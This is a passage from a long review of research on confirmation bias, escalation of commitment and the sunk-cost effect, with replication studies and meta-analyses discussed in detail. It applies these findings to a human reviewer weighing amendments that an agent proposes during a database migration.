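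A bias toward earlier judgments can also be useful in the long run if successive cases tend to be alike, as an agent's amendments may be. Braun, Urai and Donner (2018), in *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, found that people's judgments of moving dots depended on their judgments in earlier trials, not on which buttons they had pressed, and argued that this can be adaptive. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, found that earlier choices change how people accumulate new evidence, not just which answer they lean toward at the start. So a bias that works well on average could still lead a reviewer to misread an amendment that differs from the rest.

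### Her own judgment or someone else's

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a reviewer who approved a plan with one who inherited the file. Thirty people watched twelve discs appear one after another, scattered around a hidden source, and estimated where the source was. After six discs, they either judged whether the source was to the left or right of a line, or saw a cue indicating one side, which was correct 75% of the time.

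Making a judgment and being given a cue both led people to give more weight to any of the next discs that agreed with the side named. The effect was stronger for people's own judgments, even though these were less accurate than the cue in the trials used for this comparison (59% correct versus 67%).

The difference between the two conditions resembles the commitment effect, since someone else's conclusion had less influence than the person's own, but commitment may not be the only cause. People may not fully believe a cue that contradicts what they have just seen, whereas their own judgments usually match it.

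The effect also appeared only for the two discs right after the judgment or cue, which together took about 0.3 seconds. The later numbers in the 2015 experiment lasted four seconds. We can't tell from either result whether a reviewer who approves a plan on Thursday will still undervalue a bad test result on Saturday.

Park and colleagues recorded brain activity to find the stage at which contradicting evidence lost influence. They found no sign that visual areas of the parietal cortex registered it less precisely, but the information there contributed less to the final estimate. The evidence that precision was equal was fairly weak when people had made their own judgment. Still, the result is consistent with a reviewer describing the garbled addresses accurately but barely changing her view of the plan. The researchers suggest that incentives or deliberate effort could counteract the bias,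 but they did not test this.

### Choosing which evidence to see

In all these tasks, the experimenters decided what people saw. A reviewer usually has more control, because she can ask for another test, choose which logs to open, or read the contractor's security report and skip the complaints about it. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports a perceptual task in which people could choose what to look at before deciding whether to revise an earlier choice. They looked more at the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident in it, and were more likely to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled the evidence.

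That last result seems to conflict with the number and dot tasks, in which people underweighted evidence they had not selected. The difference in measures may be part of the reason, since a small change in weight can be detectable in a precise estimate of an average without changing a choice between two options. If so, bias in how people search for evidence may matter more for an approval than bias in how they weigh it, because an approval is also a choice between two options. Search bias is also harder for others to detect, because a reviewer can correctly weigh everything she has read but have chosen the wrong things to read.

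*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, an exploratory study of epidemic response, provides some evidence of one-sided searching in a more realistic task. After making allocation decisions, 17 participants selected further datasets. On average, they picked 2.94 that supported their decisions and 1.82 that opposed them (*p* = 0.011). But the study didn't compare people who had decided with people who hadn't, so participants might have preferred the same datasets before making any decision, for example because they looked more relevant.

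The peer-review experiment with the frozen graphic is a better test of professionals because it had a control group, and it detected no lasting effect of the first score. But correcting that score was unusually easy, because reviewers could blame the technical fault instead of themselves and the new evidence replaced the old instead of competing with it. Correcting an approval after a bad test result is seldom as easy, because the reviewer's original reasons for approving the plan may still be partly right.

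## Putting more into a failing plan one chose: escalation of commitment

A reviewer may accept a bad test result rather than discount it, and conclude that the troubled plan needs more money, more time or wider permissions. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action, especially one the decider chose. It can be sensible, since some troubled projects recover with more support. The psychological claim is that people who chose a project will support it through failure more than equally informed people who didn't choose it.

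### Two divisions of one company

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested this claim on 240 business students. Each played a finance executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The directors wanted to put an extra $10 million into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students looked at the past results and chose a division. Others read that another executive had already chosen one.

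The case then jumped ahead five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had kept losing money while the other had become profitable, and the rest learned the opposite. Every student then divided $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the earlier money.

After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave that division significantly more than students who had inherited the choice. After good results, it made no significant difference who had chosen. So the finding is a difference between two differences:

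$$E = (M_{\text{own, bad}} - M_{\text{other, bad}}) - (M_{\text{own, good}} - M_{\text{other, good}})$$

*M* is the average amount given to the division that got the first investment. If people just favoured whatever they had picked, both brackets would be positive and *E* would be close to zero. A large *E* means that having made the first choice affects the amount mainly when that choice has gone badly.

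No single split of the $20 million was correct. A struggling division may need the money more, and a student could reasonably give it $15 million or nothing. Only the difference in allocations between students with the same facts suggests a bias. The students also had to allocate the whole sum, so they couldn't express doubt by withholding some of it, whereas a reviewer can return an amendment and ask for more evidence.

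This experiment is much closer to the comparison between a reviewer who approved a plan and a colleague who takes over the file than the compliance experiments are. The match isn't perfect, because the students who chose a division had to study the early figures first and also wrote a short justification. They may have remembered more of the case for their division than students who only read about someone else's decision.

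### Defending the first decision

Staw explained the result as self-justification. For an executive who picked the losing division, moving the money to the other one comes close to admitting a bad decision, while investing more in the first keeps open the chance that it will recover and prove her right. An executive who inherited the choice can abandon it without that admission. The explanation accounts for both halves of the result, since people don't need to justify a choice that succeeded. It draws on the same idea of dissonance as some accounts of the low-ball effect.

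Self-justification might also lead people to look for reassuring information. One early study found that it did, but in three later experiments, including a repeat with a much larger sample, people responsible for a failure searched no more one-sidedly than others. These results suggest that the one-sided searching in the perceptual task, where people kept looking at the option they had picked, may not carry over to business decisions. They don't rule out self-justification, because people can search fairly and still interpret what they find in their own favour.

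Staw's later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), described how one escalation could lead to another. After a setback, people can often hope to recover their losses by committing more, and if that also fails, they have more to recover. For a reviewer facing five amendments, this would be the most worrying version of the effect, because each approval would make the next more likely.

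The evidence for such a cycle is thin. Staw and Fox (1977) had people make three investments in a row. Those responsible for the original decision invested more at first, but the difference did not last through the rounds. Perhaps repeated failure becomes too hard to explain away. But the comparison also weakens over time. Someone who inherits a failing division and puts $10 million into it has a decision of her own to defend, so by the second round both groups contain people who have backed the division. Similarly, the colleague who takes over the migration file would have her own decision to defend once she approved a change.

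### Attempts to repeat the result

Singer and Singer (1986) reran the condition in which people choose a division and then get bad news about it, and found no escalation. People who tend to dwell on threats, and people who think outside forces control their lives, cut the funds of the division they had chosen. People with the opposite traits divided the money about equally. But the study had no comparison group of students who had inherited the choice. If such students would have given the failing division a quarter of the money, an equal split by those who chose it would be a large responsibility effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to failure than about whether having made the choice changes that reaction.

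Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran a closer test, published in the *Economics and Business Review*. They translated Staw's case into Polish and gave it to 425 people online, using his four conditions. They excluded people who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000, leaving 365. Participants gave somewhat more to a division that had succeeded than to one that had failed. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (*p* = 0.83), and responsibility mattered no more after bad results than after good ones (*p* = 0.70).

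Białek and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.26. That figure applies to a comparison between two halves of the whole sample, but Staw's effect appears only among people who received bad news. In that group, about 90 people who had made the original choice were compared with about 90 who hadn't, so the true *d* would have to be about 0.42 to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

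A rough calculation from the published statistics, assuming four groups of equal size, puts the difference between those who had chosen the failing division and those who had inherited it at less than 0.07 standard deviations in either direction. A true effect above about 0.36 would be hard to reconcile with that result. With 60 students per group, Staw needed an observed difference of about 0.36 to reach significance in the same comparison. A modest effect is consistent with both experiments if Staw's result overstated its size, as significant results from small groups often do. Alternatively, his procedure may have produced a stronger effect than the Polish one.

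The Polish team also tested whether people who are better with numbers, or more inclined to check their first intuition, escalate less, and found no sign that they do. This is weak evidence because the study found no escalation to explain. The team also tested whether these traits changed the effect of responsibility overall, not whether they changed it specifically after bad results.

Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics, which normally means real payments and no deception. They also separated bad news from financial loss, which go together in Staw's case. A signal about an earlier investment could be good or bad, and it could come with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. This supports some role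 for responsibility but also suggests that bad news alone may not be enough. A reviewer who learns that a test failed at no cost might react differently from one who learns that the failure has already cost her department $30,000.

The newest evidence is also mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports preregistered replications of three influential experiments, with partial support for Staw's. Preregistration makes these replications more credible than most of the older studies.

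The number of successful and failed replications depends heavily on what counts as a replication. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two for Staw's experiment, the failed Polish study and a 2022 paper with mixed results, mainly about handing the decision to someone else. It leaves out the studies by Singer and Singer and by Martens and Orzen. Białek and colleagues mention further conflicting results, with escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

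### Why the results might differ

The most interesting difference between the original and the Polish study is that only Staw asked the students who chose a division to briefly explain their choice in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis didn't mention it and because writing about something makes it easier to remember, which would confuse the comparison. Their reasoning is sound, but the step may have been what made the students feel committed. In the low-ball experiment with the charity walk, there was no effect on people whom the caller interrupted before they could say yes. Clicking on "Consumer Products" in an online survey may be more like that interrupted call than like stating agreement.

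Researchers could easily test this by asking a random half of the people who choose a division to write down their reasons. The result would also matter for reviewers, because many approval forms ask for a reason. If writing down a reason creates the commitment, a form that looks like a safeguard could make the next amendment harder to refuse.

Real money could also change the result. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral note in *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020) that hypothetical scenarios strongly suggest a bias toward continuing with bad investments, while the few studies with real incentives are inconclusive. According to Białek and colleagues, the same participants in that research showed the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite in a real investment task. But incentives can't explain why Staw and the Polish team disagreed, since both used an imaginary company.

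The samples also differed. Business students in the 1970s may have taken the role of an executive more seriously than people who found a survey through friends, social media or a paid research panel. The Polish study had no attention checks. Białek and colleagues argue that bored participants would have split the money equally, which only 11% did, but a bored participant could just as easily have dragged the slider anywhere. The most important fact in the case, whether a division had succeeded or failed, changed the allocations by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Either many participants weren't reading closely or they disagreed about whether to reward success or rescue failure. Both would make a modest effect of responsibility harder to detect.

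They also consider whether commitment might pass from one person to the next, so that people defended an inherited choice as if it were their own. They reject this because people gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. That isn't quite decisive, because both groups could have felt some pull toward the earlier choice while giving more weight to the results. Testing this would require a third group who saw the same five years of results but heard nothing about an earlier investment.

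### Still preferring the option one picked

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) raised a more basic problem with the design. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, while people who inherit the choice may think the other executive picked the wrong one. Because responsibility and preference go together, either could explain why those who chose keep investing. This objection led Wallis and Wallis to give up varying responsibility in their own small experiment, reported in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*.

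An example with invented numbers shows how much preference could explain. Suppose that, after bad results, everyone gives $12 million to a division they initially thought was better and $8 million to one they thought was worse, regardless of who chose it. Everyone who chose a division preferred it, so that group gives an average of $12 million. If half of those who inherit the choice would have made it themselves, their average is $10 million. The result is a responsibility effect of $2 million without any self-justification.

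The size of this false effect depends on how much people disagree about the divisions at the start. If 90% of people would have picked the same division, and the imaginary executive picked it too, the gap falls to $0.4 million. So the same experiment could give different results in two countries, or with two versions of the figures, even if people's need to justify themselves was the same in both.

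Preference does not easily explain the whole pattern, because people who chose a division should also favour it more than others do after good results, and Staw found no such difference. It may be that nearly everyone likes the division after good results, including those who would have chosen the other one. Early preferences would then matter only when later evidence was ambiguous or disappointing.

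In a field study, Schoorman (1988) examined how supervisors rated clerical employees. Compared with supervisors who had played no part in hiring an employee, those who had taken part and supported the decision gave better ratings, and those who had taken part but opposed it gave worse ones. The ratings therefore moved toward the opinion each supervisor had held at the time of hiring, so taking part didn't by itself produce loyalty to the outcome. This fits a simple preference for or against the employee, but it also fits self-justification, because a supervisor who opposed a hire looks right if the employee does badly.

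The definition of the commitment effect also has to separate responsibility for a plan from preference for it, because reviewers who approved the migration plan mostly thought it was good, while a colleague who inherits the file may have doubted it from the start. An experimenter could have pairs of reviewers read the plan and rate it privately, then draw lots to decide whose verdict in each pair takes effect. Among the reviewers who rated the plan highly, some would have approved it and others would have had no say. If both groups treat the next amendment alike, their shared opinion of the plan explains their behaviour. If those who approved it are more lenient, having made the decision matters too.

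Preferring a plan one approved is also less clearly a bias, because good reasons for approving it can survive one failed test. Both groups in Staw's case saw the same figures, so any difference in preference came only from how they read them. But real reviewers often know things that a colleague can't get from the file, such as how carefully the agent answered questions before approval.

### Trying to win back a loss

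Glen Whyte (1986) offered an explanation of escalation based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. It doesn't depend on responsibility or preference. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to play safe when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. After a bad result, stopping a project means accepting a certain loss, while continuing offers a chance of breaking even.

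Suppose a company has lost $10 million on a project and can either stop now or invest another $10 million. If it continues, it will recover all $20 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should continue if the chance of success is above 50%.

In prospect theory, using the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to the power 0.88, so losing $20 million feels about 1.84 times as bad as losing $10 million. This alone makes continuing attractive once the chance of success reaches about 46%. The theory also holds that people give too little weight to fairly high probabilities, such as the chance of failure here. Including their estimate of this effect lowers the threshold to about 36%. The reviewer would therefore accept some poor gambles but still reject hopeless ones.

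Loss framing can explain why people hang on to failing projects. It explains less well why those who made the first decision hang on longer, because an executive who inherits a $10 million loss can also see stopping as a loss. Loss framing can explain this difference only if people take other people's losses less personally. An executive who starts the job today may treat the current position as zero and judge the next $10 million on its own. Martens and Orzen's finding that both losses and responsibility mattered would fit this explanation.

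The theory predicts that the wording of an amendment can affect a reviewer's willingness to take a risk. "Without the extra seven hours, we lose the work done so far" describes refusal as a certain loss, while "With the extra seven hours, we can finish the move" describes approval as a gain. Although both messages describe the same amendment, a reviewer affected by loss framing would be more willing to take a risk after the first.

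### Leaving things as they are

People may also continue with a plan because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people choices between several options and found that more people chose an option when it was described as the current arrangement. Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated some of these choices in a preregistered replication and found the same preference in most of them. This preference therefore has better replication evidence than Staw's responsibility effect.

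People can also prefer the status quo without having chosen it. The colleague who takes over the migration file has the same current plan as the reviewer who approved it, so this preference would affect both and wouldn't explain a difference between their decisions. It could still lead them both to a bad decision.

A preference for the status quo could push someone reviewing an amendment either way. If she sees the approved plan as the status quo, she should be reluctant to let the agent change it. If she sees the project's continuing as the status quo, she should be reluctant to refuse a change that the agent presents as necessary. Wording and timing probably matter a good deal. Refusing a change on Thursday, while the database is still running, has no effect, but refusing an extension at two o'clock on Sunday morning, with the old database offline, may be more drastic than granting it.

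Some research points to the opposite motive. Białek and colleagues list an urge to do something after bad news as one of the causes of escalation. If that is right, people will continue more readily when continuing looks like taking action and stopping looks like giving up. A reviewer may then prefer amending a change to refusing it, because an amendment lets her do something about the problem and a refusal may leave it unsolved.

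Expected regret can also increase escalation. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* reports four studies in which people escalated more when they were more likely to regret withdrawing. This effect was in addition to that of personal responsibility. A manager might continue a project, even one that somebody else started, because she could regret cancelling it if a competitor later succeeded with the same idea.

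### What the pooled literature supports

Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled the research in a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation. They used a classification by Staw and Jerry Ross, which Wallis and Wallis also describe:

- Project causes concern the plan itself, such as its expected payoff, its record so far and how close it is to completion.
- Psychological causes concern the decider, such as the need to justify an earlier choice or the wish to avoid a loss.
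- Social causes concern other people, such as the decider's reputation and standing in a group.
- Structural causes concern the organisation, such as slow communication or political resistance to change.

The meta-analysis supported the view that several separate causes contribute to escalation, so self-justification need not explain every case. However, Sleesman and colleagues concluded that researchers had concentrated on project and psychological causes "at the expense of social and structural factors". A cause with little evidence behind it may therefore be weak or may just have been studied less.

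Many of the experiments on responsibility, like Staw's, compared people who chose an option with people who inherited it. Those who chose it may invest more because they need to justify their choice or because they still prefer the option. Pooling the experiments makes the estimate of the difference between the two groups more precise, but it can't separate these explanations if the original designs didn't. The word "escalation" also doesn't necessarily imply a mistake, because a project cause such as being close to completion can be a good reason to continue.

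The choice of cases creates a similar difficulty. *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a project description published by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funding agency, points out that stopping was the correct answer in all earlier studies of ways to reduce escalation. In such studies, a person who cancels every project gets a perfect score. Similarly, a reviewer who rejected every amendment would never escalate, but would also prevent the company from finishing the migration.

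### Persistence can earn trust

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) addressed part of the gap in research on the social causes of escalation. Its three preregistered experiments tested whether people trust a decision maker more when she persists with a failing project. The researchers recruited 3,888 participants online and analysed data from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

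In the first experiment, people read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that he had finished the product anyway, and others read that he had stopped. Both groups then rated him on several traits.

| Trait | Finished the product | Stopped | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.10 | 3.77 | 0.41 |
| Benevolence | 3.65 | 3.35 | 0.40 |
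| Ability | 4.13 | 3.97 | 0.18 |
| Humour | 2.97 | 2.76 | 0.29 |

Persisting improved his ratings for integrity and benevolence more than his rating for ability. It also made him seem funnier, which has nothing to do with product development, so part of the benefit may be that people just liked him better.

The second experiment used money to measure the observers' judgment. Observers received a small sum and could send any part of it to another participant, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. The experimenters had invented this participant and assigned the decision at random, but observers believed that a real person had read the same business case and decided either to continue or to stop. Observers sent an average of 60% of their money to those who had continued and 47% to those who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more.

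The third experiment tested whether people who persist deserve the extra trust. Participants made the business decision themselves and then chose how much of the tripled money they would return. Those who continued returned 35%, and those who stopped returned 31%. The gap is small, but it means an observer would profit only from trusting those who continued, getting back about $1.05 for each dollar sent, compared with $0.93 from those who stopped. People who persisted were slightly more generous on average, but the experiment doesn't show that persisting made them so, because participants chose for themselves whether to continue.

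The same experiment tested whether people continue in order to look trustworthy. Half of the participants believed an observer would see their decision, and the others believed nobody would. Both groups were about equally likely to continue. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed the social reward so thoroughly that they act on it even in private. The simpler reading is that the reward exists but had little to do with these decisions. The sums were small and nobody had to work with the observer afterwards, so reputation might matter more inside a company.

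A reviewer can also keep her word in more than one way. Approving the nine-hour outage shows loyalty to the project and the people who want it finished, while refusing it shows loyalty to the users, to whom she promised a two-hour outage. In the trust experiments, persistence had only one meaning, so we can't tell from them which choice colleagues would admire.

### When nobody says the plan has failed

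Staw's students saw five years of losses in the division they had chosen and profits in the one they had turned down. People reviewing amendments rarely get such clear evidence of failure. They usually don't learn how the alternative would have turned out, and the message contains a request for a change but no statement that the original plan was wrong. If responsibility matters mainly after failure, as Staw found, a reviewer whose migration seems to be going well should show little escalation of commitment.

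An amendment can contain bad news that isn't stated outright. If an outage grows from two hours to nine, the original estimate was wrong by a factor of 4.5. A reviewer who sees that she approved a badly researched plan has a mistake to justify, unlike one who reads the amendment as an ordinary scheduling change. She may become stricter, or she may defend the plan by accepting the agent's explanation. Pointing out the failed estimate could therefore help some reviewers and make others more defensive.

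Staw's experiment applies most directly when an amendment follows an obvious failure. Suppose the test run garbles 3% of the addresses, and the agent then proposes to send them through the contractor's tool. Approving this would add money and risk to a plan that has just gone wrong. The reviewer who approved the plan and the colleague who inherited it would both know about the failure and could compare using the tool with stopping the migration. If the reviewer chose the tool more often than the colleague, the cause could be self-justification or a lasting preference for the plan. If they chose it equally often, they might still be making the same mistake, for example because each saw stopping as a certain loss.

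## Money, time and effort already spent: the sunk-cost effect

An executive may defend a failing division because she chose it, but the millions of dollars the company has spent on it may also influence people who had no part in the choice. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is the influence of such a cost on a decision that should depend only on future costs and benefits.

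Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a new product. Finishing it will cost another $1 million, and sales will then bring in $0.5 million. The company will be $9 million down if it stops now and $9.5 million down if it finishes. The $9 million is gone either way, and finishing loses another $0.5 million.

The past spending cancels out of any comparison like this. Let *S* be the amount already spent, *C* the cost still to pay, *V* the value of finishing (averaged over the possible outcomes) and *A* whatever the company can get by stopping, such as the resale price of its equipment. The advantage of finishing over stopping is

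$$(V - C - S) - (A - S) = V - C - A$$

If stopping brings in nothing, the company should continue only if the value still to be gained exceeds the cost still to be paid. This rule can favour finishing a bad project. If sales would bring in $3 million, the company's total loss would be $7 million if it finished and $9 million if it stopped, so it should finish even though starting the project was a mistake.

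### When more spending means less left to pay

When a project has a fixed budget, each dollar spent reduces the cost of finishing it. Suppose the budget is $10 million and the finished project will bring in $3 million in sales. After spending $2 million, the company should stop, because finishing would cost another $8 million. After spending $9 million, it should finish, because that would cost only $1 million more. A manager who compares the remaining cost with the expected sales will change her answer once spending passes $7 million. An experimenter who compared people's answers at $2 million and $9 million could mistake this correct reasoning for a bias.

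*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) cites a 1990 study by Garland in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. If the total budget was fixed, the falling cost of finishing the project could produce the same pattern.

People may also like finishing things for its own sake, which researchers call the project completion effect. To isolate the sunk-cost effect, a test therefore has to vary past spending while keeping the remaining cost and the distance from completion the same.

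### The plane that radar couldn't see

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company. In one version, the company had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect, and the project was 90% complete when another firm began selling a similar plane that was faster and more economical. In the other version, the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million of research funds to develop one, even though the other firm's better plane was already on sale.

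Of the 48 students who read the first version, 41 (85%) wanted to finish the plane. Of the 60 who read the second, 10 (17%) wanted to build it. Both versions left about $1 million to pay, so the remaining cost doesn't explain the gap. But the first plane was already 90% finished, and a student could reasonably think that $1 million would be enough to finish it but not to develop a plane from nothing.

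Arkes and Blumer had a similar worry, that a $1 million plane would sound cheap and inferior, so they repeated the second version with $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. This suggests that the low price did not put students off, but the change also made the remaining cost ten times as large as in the first version. Neither comparison keeps both the remaining cost and the state of the project equal.

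Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% among 76 students who read that the company had already invested, and 34% among 82 who read that it hadn't. This greater optimism may be a cause of the decision to continue or a result of it. Either way, a difference of 7 percentage points looks too small to explain the 69-point gap in the decisions.

The effect was also large when the story was about somebody else's company. 37 of 58 students (64%) wanted to finish the plane and 2 of 37 (5%) wanted to start it, so people can show the effect without being responsible for the first choice. In the migration example, past spending could push both the reviewer who approved the plan and the colleague who inherits the file toward approving a bad amendment, which would leave the commitment effect close to zero.

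### Theatre tickets at three prices

Arkes and Blumer's field experiment avoids the problem of remaining costs, because someone who already has a theatre ticket has nothing more to pay for it. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre paid either the normal price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7, in random order. Random pricing matters because people who willingly pay more tend to like the theatre more and would go more often anyway. The analysis left out six people who had bought tickets as couples.

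| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets on average than people in either discount group. The differences were statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, each *p*-value would be between 0.07 and 0.08. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. Oddly, the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 discount, even though it left people with a much smaller sunk cost.

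Another of their well-known results may have a simpler explanation. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, apparently because they had paid more for it. But in a later version, students imagined that they had won a free trip to either destination. They had spent nothing, yet 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip. Perhaps they assumed that the more expensive trip was better, even though they had been told to imagine preferring the other one.

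### The wish not to appear wasteful

Arkes and Blumer thought people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the money already spent. This motive resembles self-justification, but people can dislike waste even when they didn't make the original decision. The sunk-cost effect also differs from the low-ball procedure, in which people have agreed to something but haven't yet paid for it, so they have no investment to waste.

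The cleanest evidence for this explanation comes from a question put to 89 students about two identical TV dinners. A person buys one for $3 and another for $5, cooks both, and then learns that the friend who was coming to eat is ill, so she has to throw one away. Of the students, 66 didn't mind which one they ate, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Quality and remaining cost can't explain the preference for the $5 dinner, because the dinners were the same and she had already paid for both. But choosing the $5 dinner does no harm, so the result is evidence that people consider waste when their options are otherwise equal. That is much weaker than evidence that they will lose money to avoid waste.

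Sunk costs can also make people refuse to spend, because they dislike waste. In another question, a printing company had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press, and a bankrupt competitor then offered it a better press for $10,000. Of the students told that it had bought trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) accepted the offer, but only 43 of 81 (53%) did when it had bought a press, which the second one would make redundant. Similarly, if the company had already paid for software to clean up its customers' addresses, a reviewer might reject a good amendment that replaced it.

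Zhu and Feldman (2025) tested the explanation further in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, a registered report that repeated three studies Arkes published in 1996. Each of the 659 American participants read three scenarios.

In the scenario closest to the plane scenario, a company had spent $80,000 developing a tent and was 90% finished when a competitor released a better one. Participants could finish the tent or sell the material for $10,000. Some read that a roofer would buy the material to use as a tarpaulin, and others read that they could sell it as scrap. Under the decision rule, this difference should not affect the choice, but 228 of 328 people (70%) wanted to finish the tent in the scrap version, compared with 198 of 331 (60%) in the roofer version. In the original study, the figures were 88% and 66%.

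This supports only a modest role for waste, since most people wanted to finish the tent even when someone could use the cloth. Past spending was the same in both groups, so the study tests whether waste helps explain the sunk-cost effect and doesn't measure the effect itself.

The second successful replication is weaker support than it seems. Participants judged which of two men was more likely to pay for a third film. Both had paid for two films, but only one had earlier turned down a cheap three-film pass. Of the participants, 37% chose the man who had never been offered the pass, 8% chose the man who had turned it down, and 55% thought the two were equally likely to pay. But when Zhu and Feldman asked about reasons, participants rated avoiding waste the least important of four and consistency with earlier behaviour the most important.

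The third study did not replicate. Of 330 people whose old tax software had become worthless, 61% were willing to buy a new package for $100. When a rebate for the old software brought the price of the new package down to $100, 65% of another 329 people were willing to buy it. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). But the rebate didn't change how wasteful the purchase seemed here, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

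### Using a purchase and continuing a project

The theatre tickets and the plane involve different kinds of decision. A ticket holder has paid in full and only has to decide whether to use the ticket, while someone with an unfinished project has to pay more before it is worth anything. Roth and colleagues treated the two kinds separately in a meta-analysis of about 100 results on monetary sunk costs, from research between 1976 and 2013.

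| | Using something already bought | Continuing a project |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (Cohen's *d*) | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Longer time since the first payment | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
| Familiarity with economics | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Older participants | Smaller effect | No clear difference |
| Surveys and field studies instead of imagined scenarios | No clear difference | Larger effect |

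For a yes-or-no decision, an effect of 0.44 is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people continuing. The two averages did not differ significantly. The individual results varied far more than by chance, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular case.

The effect of time on ticket use fits the theatre experiment, in which the difference disappeared after about six months. One explanation is that people gradually write off a payment mentally. Projects are different because people usually keep adding money and work. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that elapsed time may itself be an investment, and a project that has run longer may also be closer to completion. So the larger effect over time for projects doesn't show that an old payment becomes more influential.

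The effects they pooled can include other influences in project decisions, such as the wish to finish. Studies that didn't control for such influences found slightly smaller effects, not the larger ones we might expect, though the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. Publication bias is also a concern. By their formula, about 150 additional results averaging zero would reduce the overall effect to 0.2, but the formula doesn't estimate how many such results exist.

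Two studies suggest that the sunk-cost effect is not universal. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification product to households in Zambia at different prices and found no evidence that people who had paid more used more of it. Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored what the journey had cost when deciding whether to keep digging.

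The result on familiarity with economics suggests that training may not solve the problem. Arkes and Blumer had also found this. They gave the ski question to 61 students in an economics course who had learned about sunk costs that semester, and 33% chose the $100 trip, compared with 36% of psychology students who had never taken economics.

### Hours instead of dollars

A project like the migration uses people's time as well as money. In 2001, Soman reported that sunk time influenced people much less than sunk money, perhaps because they find it harder to keep mental accounts of hours. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans in a registered report, *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*.

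In one study, participants imagined having a theatre ticket and a ticket for a rock concert they would enjoy more. The theatre ticket had cost them more, either in money or in time. When the cost was money, 48.2% chose the theatre, compared with 13.3% when the cost was time. This agrees with Soman's result, but the study had no group without a sunk cost. A high price may also be a stronger sign of a good performance than hours spent getting a ticket.

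The second study is more useful here because it had such a group and both options would take the same resources to finish. Participants imagined entering an invention competition and choosing between a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump. They learned that last year's winner had also designed a rocket engine. Some read that they had already invested heavily in the engine.

| Resource | Chose the engine, nothing invested | Chose the engine, already invested |
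|---|---|---|
| Money | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Time | 7.1% | 34.5% |

Having already spent money raised the share of people who chose the engine by 20 percentage points, and having already spent time raised it by 27. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, so the best conclusion is that both matter. Soman had found an effect for money (55.1% against 24.0%) but practically none for time.

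Both inventions had the same remaining cost, so a preference for the lower cost can't have been mistaken for a bias in these results. But participants who had invested in the engine could infer that they had once preferred it, while the control group had no such hint. The same problem of early preference affects Staw's experiment. Even with this hint, about two thirds of the participants with a sunk cost switched to the pump.

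In the third study, Petrov and colleagues had some people read a passage about the economic value of time. Soman had found that a lesson on this topic made people more sensitive to sunk time, but the passage had no detectable effect.

### Mental effort

The company pays for the migration, but reviewing the plan takes the reviewer's own time and concentration. If she spent an afternoon checking it line by line, she can't get that effort back, and rejecting the plan might feel like wasting it.

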